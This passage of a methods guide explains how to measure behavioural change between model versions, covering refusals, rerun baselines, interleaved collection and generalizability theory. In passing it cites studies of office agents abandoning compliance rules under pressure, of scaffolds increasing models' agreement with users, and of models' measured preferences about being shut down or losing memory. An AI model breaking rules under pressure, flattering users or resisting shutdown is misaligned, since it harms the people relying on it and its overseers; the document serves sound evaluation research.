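Successive versions may behave differently in long conversations even if they behave alike in new ones. With one judge, the score fell by 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 1.20 for the later Claude Opus 5. The company should therefore store a few long conversations and put some of its prompts at the end of them, using the same stored text for both versions.

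These conversations do not need thousands of messages. Sonnet 4.5's score had dropped after one step of the coding session, and Sonnet 4.6's after 25. Real sessions on unrelated work had about the same effect, so the stored conversations do not have to match each user's task exactly.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies can't receive a trait score because the version refuses, returns nothing, exceeds the length limit or ignores the requested format. Leaving these replies out can make versions appear to differ on the trait when they don't. Suppose version A averages 6.2 for plainness over 100 prompts, including an average of 3 on the 20 most awkward ones. If version B refuses those 20 and answers the other 80 exactly as A does, B averages 7.0. It appears plainer than A only because its average excludes the 20 awkward prompts.

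Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Shao and colleagues allowed "N/A" as an answer to questionnaire items that made no sense for an AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8% of items without a usable answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash 16.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 1.9%. The pattern of missing answers alone identified the model in 67% to 78% of cases. Missing answers also affect the scores, because each dimension's score is the average of the items a model did answer, and two models may have answered different ones.

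These rates understate how often the models declined on the first attempt. Shao and colleagues resent an item after an "N/A" or an unreadable reply, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first usable answer. If the attempts are independent, a version that declines half the time has a recorded rate of $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and one that declines 80% of the time has a recorded rate of 33%. The company should record the first reply and repeat a request only when the connection has failed.

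The way missing answers are scored can also change a conclusion. Ding and colleagues asked three models to continue a coding task after two kinds of earlier conversation, one of which was a real session. When they left out replies without a usable command, all three models did significantly better after the real session. When they scored those replies as zero, the advantage shrank for all three and remained significant only for Kimi K2.6.

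Scoring a refusal as 0 can also be wrong, because refusing to discuss medicine is different from confirming a wrong dose. The company should count refusals, empty replies and formatting failures separately and compare their rates between versions, as it does with trait scores. It can then recalculate the correction score with these replies scored at 0 and again at 10 to see whether they could change the result.

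### Freezing and archiving

After the pilot, the company freezes the exact text of every input, including spaces, along with the settings, the judge model's instructions and the rules for missing answers. Ding and colleagues wrote down the questions, models and analysis for their main comparison before collecting data. For each planning document, they later published a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. As they point out, a hash does not show when someone wrote the document. The company could solve this by giving the hash to an outsider on the day it freezes the set.

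The company should also keep every raw answer, because providers can stop offering a version. When Ding and colleagues wanted to recheck DeepSeek V3, their original provider no longer offered it, and they had to find it elsewhere. If A is withdrawn, the company can still score its saved answers with a new judge model, but it can't ask A new questions.

### Renewing the set

A frozen set becomes less useful over time. If the company publishes its prompts, they may enter the training data of later versions, as the questionnaires did. Keeping them private helps, but the provider of a closed model still receives every prompt the company sends. The company should therefore check whether its contract allows the provider to train on them.

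People's use of the assistant also changes. Sheahan and Carroll tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of them and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in current use. The estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is fairly good for such old material. For misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

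The company can keep part of the set permanently hidden to guard against training on the public prompts. If a gap between the public and hidden scores appears only with a new version, that is a sign that the version has learned the public prompts. However, outsiders can't inspect the hidden prompts, which go out of date like any others. The company can replace another part of the set at intervals to keep up with changes in use, but a change in the score may then come from the new prompts rather than from the new version.

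An overlap period helps with that problem. The company runs the old and new sets side by side on at least one version. In this invented example, version C follows B:

| Version | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | not run |
| B | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| C | not run | 5.3 |

Without the overlap, the company would compare 5.8 with 5.3 and conclude that C corrects users less plainly than B. On the new set, though, C scores 0.2 points higher than B. The company still can't estimate A's score on the new set by subtracting B's 0.7-point drop from A's 6.2, because the new prompts may affect A differently, just as the instruction to reason step by step affected the two GPT-4 snapshots differently. If A is still available, the company should run it on the new set too. If not, it should run C on the old prompts and compare A with C only on those.

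## Running the same version again to find the noise floor

Once the company in the invented example has frozen its reference prompts, it can run them on versions A and B and compare the scores. It also needs to know the *noise floor*, which is how much the scores differ when the same procedure is repeated on the same version. A fall from 6.2 to 5.8 would mean little if A's own average often moved by 0.4 between runs.

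### Three baselines

The company can compare A with itself in three ways, each of which captures a different kind of variation:

| Baseline | What the company changes | What the difference in scores contains |
|---|---|---|
| Same-version rerun | Nothing: A answers the same prompts again | Sampling noise, plus any change in the service between the runs |
| Reworded prompts | A answers new wordings of the same requests | Prompt sensitivity as well as sampling noise |
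| A change believed harmless | A runs with compressed (less precise) weights or on another host | Effects of running the model differently, as well as sampling noise |

Rerunning the same version gives the lowest threshold for a difference, because sampling noise in the averages shrinks as the company collects more answers. Measuring a change believed to be harmless gives a better sense of how large a difference must be to matter. If moving A to another host shifts its score by 0.3 and no user notices, a 0.3 shift between A and B is hard to call a change of character.

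### Comparing the fall of 0.4 with a rerun

Suppose that each version gives 600 answers, and that repeated answers to the same prompt have scores with a variance of 1.5 (both figures are invented). The standard error of the difference between two runs, which is the standard deviation that sampling noise alone would give it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5}{600} + \frac{1.5}{600}} \approx 0.07$$

If the company kept rerunning A, about 95% of the differences between two runs would be smaller than 0.14. The fall of 0.4 is almost three times as large, so sampling noise can't credibly explain it. The company should still run A again, because the formula is reliable only if the answers are independent and the service stays the same. If two runs of A differed by 0.3, one of those conditions would probably not hold.

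Even a clear result covers only the prompts in the set. If all 600 answers were to the one prompt about Sydney, the standard error would still be 0.07, but the company would learn only how A and B handle a single mistake about Australia. Collecting 60,000 answers to that prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.007 without telling the company anything about other prompts.

### Swapping the model behind an office agent

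Kang and colleagues included a rerun baseline in their study of office agents. Their 96 test items came from 12 workplace scenarios, each in a different regulated field. Every scenario appeared with four kinds of pressure (none, urgency, a manager's demand, or an argument that the rule was not legitimate), and both with and without an explicit order to follow the rules. Three open-weight models answered each item five times under four conditions, which makes 5,760 runs:

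- with the persona and memory files
- with the same files in a fresh session, as the rerun
- without the files
- with the files and a note telling the agent that its backend had changed but its identity and values had not

A judge model decided whether the agent's choice still followed the rules after the user challenged it. These are the differences in the share of runs that did, in percentage points:

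| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, rerun | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Gemma, rerun | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, rerun | +0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Swapping GLM for Gemma changed compliance by about four times the largest difference between reruns. This is reasonable evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on its model as well as its files. The evidence for a difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is weaker. The interval for that difference starts at 0.1, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs, so even a small correction would widen the interval to include zero.

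The reruns also give only a rough estimate of the noise. DeepSeek's two sessions differed by 0.2 points, but the interval around that difference extends to about 3 points on either side. A company that used 0.2 as its noise floor would raise many false alarms. Kang and colleagues describe the 0.7-point gap between GLM and DeepSeek as within the rerun variation, yet it is larger than either model's own rerun difference. Their description is correct only if the rerun variation includes those wide intervals, and even then the models could still behave differently.

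Two features of the data add to the uncertainty. The 96 items share 12 scenarios, and the paper does not explain whether the intervals account for similar results within a scenario. The analysis also left out 80 of the 5,760 final answers because the judge could not classify them. Of these, 60 came from GLM, 13 to 20 in each condition. If all of GLM's missing answers in the first condition had broken the rules, its compliance would have been about 90% or 91% instead of 93.8%, a change about as large as the effect of swapping models.

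Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agents how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The judge rated the agents' stated commitment to the rules 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, and the models' averages ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as one about the policy for a given scenario, might separate the models better, but they did not try one. The note about the backend made no clear difference to any model's compliance.

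### Rewording the prompts and changing the host

A rewording baseline requires a second set of prompts that ask for the same things. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models give nearly identical answers to creative requests. They first asked models to "Write a metaphor about time", then found that the original study had used "involving" instead of "about". When they repeated the request with "involving", a measure of variety across all the models' answers rose by 3.4 to 4.6, depending on how they computed it. Variety within single models did not shift by that much.

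For comparison, the same measure rose from 44 to 120, averaged over twelve topics, when the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. That prompt asks for something different, so it would be a poor rewording baseline. The small effect of "involving" may not be due to the word alone. Schaeffer and colleagues collected those answers later than the others, so a change in the services could have contributed.

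A and B answer the same wordings, so a change in wording that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them. Even if rewording lowers A's score by 0.3, a fall of 0.4 from A to B may not be mostly prompt sensitivity. To find out, the company needs to give the new wordings to B too and check whether B still scores lower than A.

Another host is a useful baseline only if it runs the model properly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers. Others returned empty replies or cut answers off before the advertised length limit. The hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than the more established Qwen3. If the company included such faults in its baseline, the noise floor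 would be too high and could hide a real change in B.

Unofficial resellers can be much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the official services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through each reseller. The researchers also ran a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from its replies to selected questions, on 24 combinations of reseller and model. In 11, the replies did not match the advertised model. The test is fairly reliable. When the researchers knew which model was answering, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

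Switching to a different model can also look harmless on one test and lower the score on another. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on GPQA-Diamond but 11 points lower on a mathematics competition. The company should use an official channel for its host baseline, and should not assume that a change will leave the correction score unaffected just because another score stayed the same.

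### Collecting both versions at the same time

If the company ran all of A's prompts on Monday and all of B's on Thursday, it could not separate a difference between the versions from a difference between the days. *Interleaved collection* avoids this. The company lists every prompt three times, once for A, once for A's rerun and once for B, then shuffles the list and sends the requests over several days. A general fault on Wednesday would then affect all three sets of answers about equally. A fault in B's endpoint alone could still mislead the company, so it should also check each day's scores.

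The evidence that performance depends on the time of day or week is weaker than it first appears. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) used OpenAI's own service to send one physics question to the same GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They collected 6,930 answers. The average score did not drift, but they found six cycles, with periods from about nine hours to a week, and attributed 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages to these cycles.

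Chance could explain much of this. Their method tested 87 possible frequencies, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, so about four would pass even if there were no cycles. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so sampling noise alone should give averages of ten answers a variance of about 0.0068. The variance calculated from the published figures is about 0.0069, so any effect of time was probably small. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran one GPT-4.1 setup over five days, including a weekend, and found that responses were faster at the weekend but average results were fairly stable.

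*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tests on many models once a day for two weeks in August 2026. The three best models often swapped places, but with one run a day, the study can't separate changes in the service from sampling noise. For a model that passes 80% of a hundred tests on average, sampling noise could give the daily score a standard deviation of up to 4 percentage points.

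But services sometimes change without a new name. In a trial in July, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. Interleaving costs nothing extra, so the company should do it even if such changes are rare. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing requests evenly over at least a full week, which is sensible even for someone who doubts the cycles they report.

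### One GPT-4o snapshot, opposite results

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used the same GPT-4o snapshot to study how a judge model's preferences shape an agent that learns from its verdicts. The agent had eleven instructions to choose from, such as "Solve step by step" or "Use analogies". In each round, it drew one at random according to a set of weights and used it to answer a task. GPT-4o compared the answer with one written under a fixed instruction. A win raised the weight of the chosen instruction, and a loss lowered it.

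Liu tested whether habits learned on one kind of task affected the next kind. Liu trained an agent on text tasks and then on visual tasks described in words, and compared its final weights with those of an agent trained only on the visual tasks. The coupling coefficient measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and 0 means they are identical. In May 2026, eight runs gave an average of 1.18, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same procedure and snapshot name all gave exactly 0.

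The two batches clearly differ, and Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update", but an update doesn't explain the exact zeros well. The agent draws its instructions at random, so two agents would almost never finish with identical weights, even if the judge also picked winners at random. Identical weights are much more likely if the weights never changed, which could happen if the program received no verdict it could read.

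Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. In a separate check with GPT-4o as judge, accuracy and a measure of how unequal the weights were both came out as 0. Liu excluded this result as a "data artifact". Thirty runs with another judge, Qwen-plus, averaged 0.19, but 25 of them gave zero, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. The effect was therefore either absent or about as strong as usual. A program that sometimes fails would produce this pattern, while a judge with weakened preferences would more likely produce values in between.

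The strongest evidence against a lasting update is a later rerun. On 27 June, Liu tested the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned. None of ten runs gave zero, and the averages were 1.25 and 1.01 for two learning rules. If OpenAI changed the snapshot, it must have reversed the change by then or applied it to only some routes. Liu still attributes the earlier zeros to a change of version. Liu also describes this test inconsistently, calling it a replication on the official service in one passage and writing in another that nobody attempted such a replication.

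A change in serving is a more plausible cause. Both original batches went through api2d, a proxy that passes requests on to the model. Error messages, empty replies or a new reply format would fit the zeros better than a switch to another model, because a substitute judge would still have given verdicts and moved the weights. Fingerprint tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that some resellers do switch models, although their study could not establish whether any endpoint changed over time. GPT-4o's raw replies from June would probably settle the question, but the paper does not report examining them.

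### What to record with each answer

Besides the frozen inputs and the raw answers, the company should save these details of each request:

- the model name it requested, the name the service returned and any system fingerprint
- the host, the type of interface, and the date and time
- the temperature, length limit, reasoning effort and other settings
- any error message, the number of tokens in the reply and the reason the reply ended
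- every retry, and the score the program finally recorded

The type of interface can affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent test between its own interface and a standard alternative. Settings in the request may also fail to reach the model, so recording them is not enough. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, the reasoning setting was never passed on, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Recording the number of tokens in each reply can help reveal such a fault.

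Saving intermediate results is also worthwhile. Liu did not store the agents' final weights in May, so nobody can calculate the paper's preferred distance measure for that batch.

### When a version is retired during a study

A provider can withdraw a version before the baselines are complete. Schaeffer and colleagues began with fifteen models and collected 50 metaphors about time from each. By the time they tried the "involving" wording, the providers had retired Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (preview), so they compared the two wordings on the remaining thirteen models, with 650 responses per wording. If they had compared all 750 original responses with the 650 new ones, part of any difference could have come from the missing models.

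This solution works for a study of many models but not for a company that has only one old version. If A becomes unavailable before the company reruns it, the company can still estimate sampling noise from the saved answers, provided that A answered each prompt more than once. But the company can't use those answers to get the other two baselines or to check whether the service changed between A's answers and B's.

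The company should therefore collect all three baselines while A is in normal use, and run A once more alongside B when B arrives. It could also run some extra prompts on A and save the answers, in case it later has a question about a new version that the current set does not cover. If A's weights are open, the company can download them with the software that runs them and repeat the tests at any time.

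## Dividing the variation among version, prompt, system message and chance

The company can rerun version A to see how much the scores vary by chance, but they also depend on the prompt and the system message. *Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation comes from each source. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam presented it in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and education researchers have since used it to study how much an essay's mark depends on the task and the marker.

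Strong prompt sensitivity doesn't by itself make a comparison between versions unreliable. If both versions answer the same prompts, any effect a prompt has equally on both scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Apart from sampling noise, the uncertainty in the comparison comes from how much the difference between versions varies across prompts or system messages.

In the theory's terms, a tester begins by defining a universe of admissible observations, the set of all measurements they would accept. A pupil's essay mark is one draw from that universe, because another examiner or topic would have been just as acceptable. The pupil is the object of measurement, and the examiner and the topic are *facets*, meaning conditions that can vary. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) applies these terms to automated essay marking. For the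 company, the object of measurement is the version, and the facets are the prompt, the system message and the repetition.

### A score as a sum of effects

The calculation is simplest with a *crossed* design, in which every version answers every prompt under every system message the same number of times. If A answered only under an encouraging system message and B only under a strict one, nobody could separate the effect of the version from that of the system message.

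Some facets can't be crossed. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered each test question in several ways. Each altered wording belongs to one question, so the wordings are *nested* within questions. The company's wordings are nested too, because the third wording of the request about Sydney is unrelated to the third wording of the request about medicine. To keep the formulas short, we assume that each prompt is a separate situation with a single wording.

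The score for version $v$, prompt $p$, system message $s$ and repetition $r$ is then

$$Y_{vpsr} = \mu + V_v + P_p + S_s + (VP)_{vp} + (VS)_{vs} + (PS)_{ps} + (VPS)_{vps} + e_{vpsr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms are effects that raise or lower the score:

| Term | What it could mean for the correction score |
|---|---|
| $V$ | B corrects users less plainly than A on average |
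| $P$ | Both versions correct a wrong dose more plainly than a flawed business plan |
| $S$ | Both versions are gentler when the system message asks for encouragement |
| $VP$ | B is as plain as A about the dose, but much gentler about the business plan |
| $VS$ | B follows the encouraging message more closely than A |
| $PS$ | The encouraging message softens both versions' replies about the plan, but not about the dose |
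| $VPS$ | B becomes gentler than A only about business plans, and only under the encouraging message |
| $e$ | The same version answers the same input more plainly on a second try |

Each kind of effect has a variance, written $\sigma^2_P$ for prompts, $\sigma^2_{VP}$ for the version-by-prompt interaction, and so on. The theory assumes the effects are independent, so their variances add up to the total variance. A judge model would be one more facet. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance.

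### What cancels when both versions get the same prompts

To compare A with B, the company averages each version's scores over the same prompts, system messages and repetitions, and subtracts. The terms $\mu$, $P$, $S$ and $PS$ have the same values in both averages, so they cancel. With a bar for an average, this leaves

$$\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A = (V_B - V_A) + \overline{(VP)_B - (VP)_A} + \overline{(VS)_B - (VS)_A} + \overline{(VPS)_B - (VPS)_A} + (\bar e_B - \bar e_A)$$

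Four invented prompts show what this means. The table gives average scores, and sampling noise is small enough to ignore:

| Prompt | A | B, if the difference is constant | B, if the difference varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Capital of Australia | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Wrong date | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Business plan | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Average | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A's scores range over six points across the four prompts, so A is highly sensitive to the prompt. If the difference between A and B is constant, this sensitivity doesn't matter, because B scores 0.4 points lower whichever prompt the company picks. If the difference varies, B scores higher than A on two prompts and lower on the other two. The average fall is still 0.4 points, but its standard error is about 0.6, so four other prompts could easily have produced a rise.

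With $n_p$ prompts, $n_s$ system messages and $n_r$ repetitions, the variance of the measured difference is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{VP}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{VS}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{VPS}}{n_p n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_p n_s n_r}\right)$$

The prompts' own variance, $\sigma^2_P$, does not appear. It would appear, as $2\sigma^2_P/n_p$, if each version had answered a different set of prompts.

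If the company's claim concerns only its own system message, $VS$ becomes part of the difference it wants to measure and $VPS$ merges with $VP$. Only the first and last terms of the formula remain. Suppose that the 600 answers per version came from 40 prompts with 15 answers each, and that sampling noise has a variance of 1.5, as before. The standard error of the difference then depends on the other (invented) variances like this:

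| Prompt variance | Version-by-prompt variance | Standard error, same prompts | Standard error, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

If both versions answer the same prompts, a tenfold increase in the prompts' own variance doesn't change the standard error. Increasing the version-by-prompt variance from 0.2 to 1.0 nearly doubles the standard error, so a fall of 0.4 is then less than two standard errors from zero. More answers to the same 40 prompts would hardly help, because the standard error would be 0.22 even with no sampling noise.

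System messages work the same way. In the earlier example with five messages, the interval around the average was wide because B's score fell under some messages and rose under others. A message that made both versions two points gentler would not have widened the interval.

The prompts' own effects don't always cancel fully when A and B are compared. The correction score can't exceed 10, so easy prompts leave less room for a difference than hard ones, and mixing the two is enough to produce some interaction between version and prompt. The effects also don't cancel if B refuses some prompts that A answers.

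### How large the interactions are in practice

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 answers to each from every model. Some prompts were small rewordings, while others added an example or told the model to be a highly creative person. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality, and the researchers also counted them:

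| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The last interaction figure comes from subtracting the other three from 100%. The prompts' share was almost nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas, yet the interaction's share was nearly the same. Originality's greater sensitivity to the prompt therefore doesn't make comparisons of it far less reliable when models are given the same prompts. By these shares, giving two models different prompts would double the standard error for originality but raise it by less than a fifth for the number of ideas. The 12 models came from several makers, so the model's share may be smaller among successive versions of one model, and nobody can infer the size of the interaction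 between those versions and the prompts from this study.

Interactions between model and prompt can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had a pair of paraphrased prompts under which the models ranked in partly opposite orders.

The effect of a system message or of the software around a model can also depend on the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested several models on questions that tempt a model to agree with the user. Each model answered directly and also through a scaffold, a program that splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the results. The scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across all the models was only 0.2 points, so the average alone makes the scaffold look harmless.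 This scaffold also removed the answer options from most of the intermediate calls, a bigger change than a new instruction about tone.

Messing reanalysed the ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The data covered 17 models in six harnesses (combinations of system message, tools and controlling program). The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. That alone gives the difference between two models in the same harness a standard deviation of about 5 points. The published intervals included only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they didn't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the interaction and the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A customer who will use only one harness can leave the interaction out, just as the company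 can ignore system messages it doesn't deploy.

### When shared prompt effects count as noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured sampling noise and prompt sensitivity separately but did not separate the part of prompt sensitivity that models share. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as happiness, religion and abortion. For each model and question they calculated

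$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The first term, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is the standard deviation of ten answers to one prompt with different seeds. The second, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, is the standard deviation over 30 system messages, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the person answering. The denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. Three of the 120 pairs of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the remaining 117 pairs (42%).

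This is good evidence that one answer to one prompt is a poor guide to a model's values. It does not mean that 42% of comparisons between models would fail, because the friendly and combative tones both tended to shift the models in the same direction. This shared shift would cancel if every model answered in every tone. Averaging over the 30 messages would reduce the noise further.

Other features of the study raise or lower the ratio. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise when the two sources are independent. For GPT-4o, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes some sampling noise, because the model gave one answer per message at its default temperature. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably too low, because the researchers recorded $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ as zero for every question. Anthropic's service has no seed setting, and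 they queried the model at deterministic settings.

One of their results does look like a damaging interaction. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o and three other models always gave the highest score, 10. Sonnet gave a different answer under 25 of the other 29 system messages than it did under the first. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-4o on this question therefore depends on the system message, even though the question's median ratio was a reassuring 0.57.

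### Estimating the variances

The traditional method is *analysis of variance*. To estimate the version-by-prompt interaction under one system message, the company takes each version's average on each prompt and subtracts the score expected from the version's and the prompt's overall averages. It sums the squares of these differences, multiplies by the number of repetitions and divides by the degrees of freedom, which are $(2-1)(40-1) = 39$ for two versions and 40 prompts. The result is a mean square, $MS_{VP}$.

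Sampling noise would make this number positive even without an interaction. Its expected value is $\sigma^2_e + n_r\sigma^2_{VP}$, while the mean square of the repeated answers, $MS_e$, has an expected value of $\sigma^2_e$. Subtracting gives

$$\hat\sigma^2_{VP} = \frac{MS_{VP} - MS_e}{n_r}$$

If $MS_{VP}$ is 4.5 and $MS_e$ is 1.5, the estimated version-by-prompt variance with 15 repetitions is $(4.5 - 1.5)/15 = 0.2$. The other variances come from similar subtractions.

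The estimate is sometimes negative, although a variance can't be. With an $MS_{VP}$ of 1.2, for example, it would be −0.02. This happens when the true variance is small compared with the noise, and researchers usually replace the negative estimate with zero. The zero means that the test couldn't detect an interaction, but one may still exist.

The company needs at least two answers to every prompt from each version, because with only one it can't separate the most complex interaction from sampling noise. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had models rate school lessons and analyzed four factors (lesson, rating task, model and prompt). The remainder, the variation their analysis leaves unexplained, combines the four-way interaction with noise. The problem is worse if the analysis omits interactions altogether. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM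 Responses* (2026) included only the separate effects of brand, language, provider and prompt, and warns against treating the remainder as pure repeat noise. Such an analysis would be of little use to the company, because the version-by-prompt interaction would be hidden in the remainder.

The main alternative is a *mixed model*, which contains both fixed and random effects. Software finds the variances that best fit the data, usually by restricted maximum likelihood. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that this gives the same estimates as analysis of variance when the crossed design is complete, so the company gains little from a mixed model unless some answers are missing. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, a generalized linear mixed model describes the probability of a right answer. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of model to AI benchmarks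 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Neither method can detect a faulty prompt. In one of Messing's analyses, of the multiple-choice test MMLU, prompt wording and its interactions contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

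### Five ways of asking about preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used generalizability theory to study what models appear to prefer. In August 2026, Hung tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including being shut down, losing their memory between conversations and doing repetitive work. The study used five *instruments*, or ways of asking:

- The model chose between two described outcomes.
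- It collected points from a list of options while a cost, stated in numbers, increased. The score was the level at which it stopped.
- It did the same with the cost stated in words.
- It gave an exchange rate between two outcomes.
- It predicted which of two outcomes it would choose.

Hung repeated the whole set five times, which required 11,400 answers. Because the instruments use different scales, Hung standardised each model's scores within each instrument to have the same average and spread. The scores therefore measure a model's profile, meaning which outcomes it accepts more readily than others. The model-by-outcome effect is the part of that profile that is specific to the model and stable across instruments.

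Three models had missing scores, so the main analysis covers the other five. These are the variances that the standardisation did not set to zero:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeated answers | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The outcome effect and the instrument-by-outcome interaction are the same for every model. Together they make up almost half of the variation, but they cancel when someone compares two models. The three-way interaction does not cancel, because it describes how an instrument changes one model's profile differently from another's. Its share of the model-specific signal is

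$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 87.6\%$$

Estimation error can produce a share above zero even if the instruments agree perfectly. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single profile that determined its answers to all five instruments. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. The real share is far above that maximum, and it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one model, any one instrument or a group of four unusual outcomes.

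Hung also calculated a *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variance in the measured profiles that would survive a fresh draw of instruments and repetitions. Averaging over five instruments divides the three-way variance by 5, and averaging over five instruments with five repetitions each divides the noise by 25:

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = 0.348$$

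So about a third of the differences between the models' measured profiles would carry over to new instruments. With one instrument and one repetition, the coefficient falls to 0.051. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

The coefficient varied greatly between outcomes when Hung analysed each one separately. It was 0.894 for whether a model would keep human oversight and 0.769 for accepting criticism. For weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories, the estimated variance between models was negative, so Hung set it to zero. The five models may still differ on those four outcomes in ways the instruments could not detect.

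Hung's study is strong evidence that the method of asking matters, but the 87.6% figure doesn't directly apply to rewording a prompt. Choosing between two outcomes and naming an exchange rate are different tasks. Under Messing's rule, prompts are variants of one another only if the task and answer format stay the same, so the five instruments would not qualify. If the company only rewords its requests, the interaction may well be smaller.

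The missing models also limit the study. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Hermes, a model built on Llama's weights, often ran past the length limit, and Llama was missing some scores too. The five remaining models came from different makers, so the study doesn't show how much successive versions of one model would disagree.

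The company should avoid standardising the scores, although doing so was reasonable for comparing profiles. Standardising would set the average correction score to zero for both A and B, which would remove the fall from 6.2 to 5.8 before the analysis.

### Coefficients from a handful of models

A coefficient can look precise and still be very uncertain. In a study with 60,112 scored answers, Gringras calculated a coefficient of 0.251 for an overall safety score that combines four benchmarks, with each model tested directly and through three scaffolds. The coefficient's 95% interval extends from 0 to 0.879, so the safety score could be almost worthless or very reliable.

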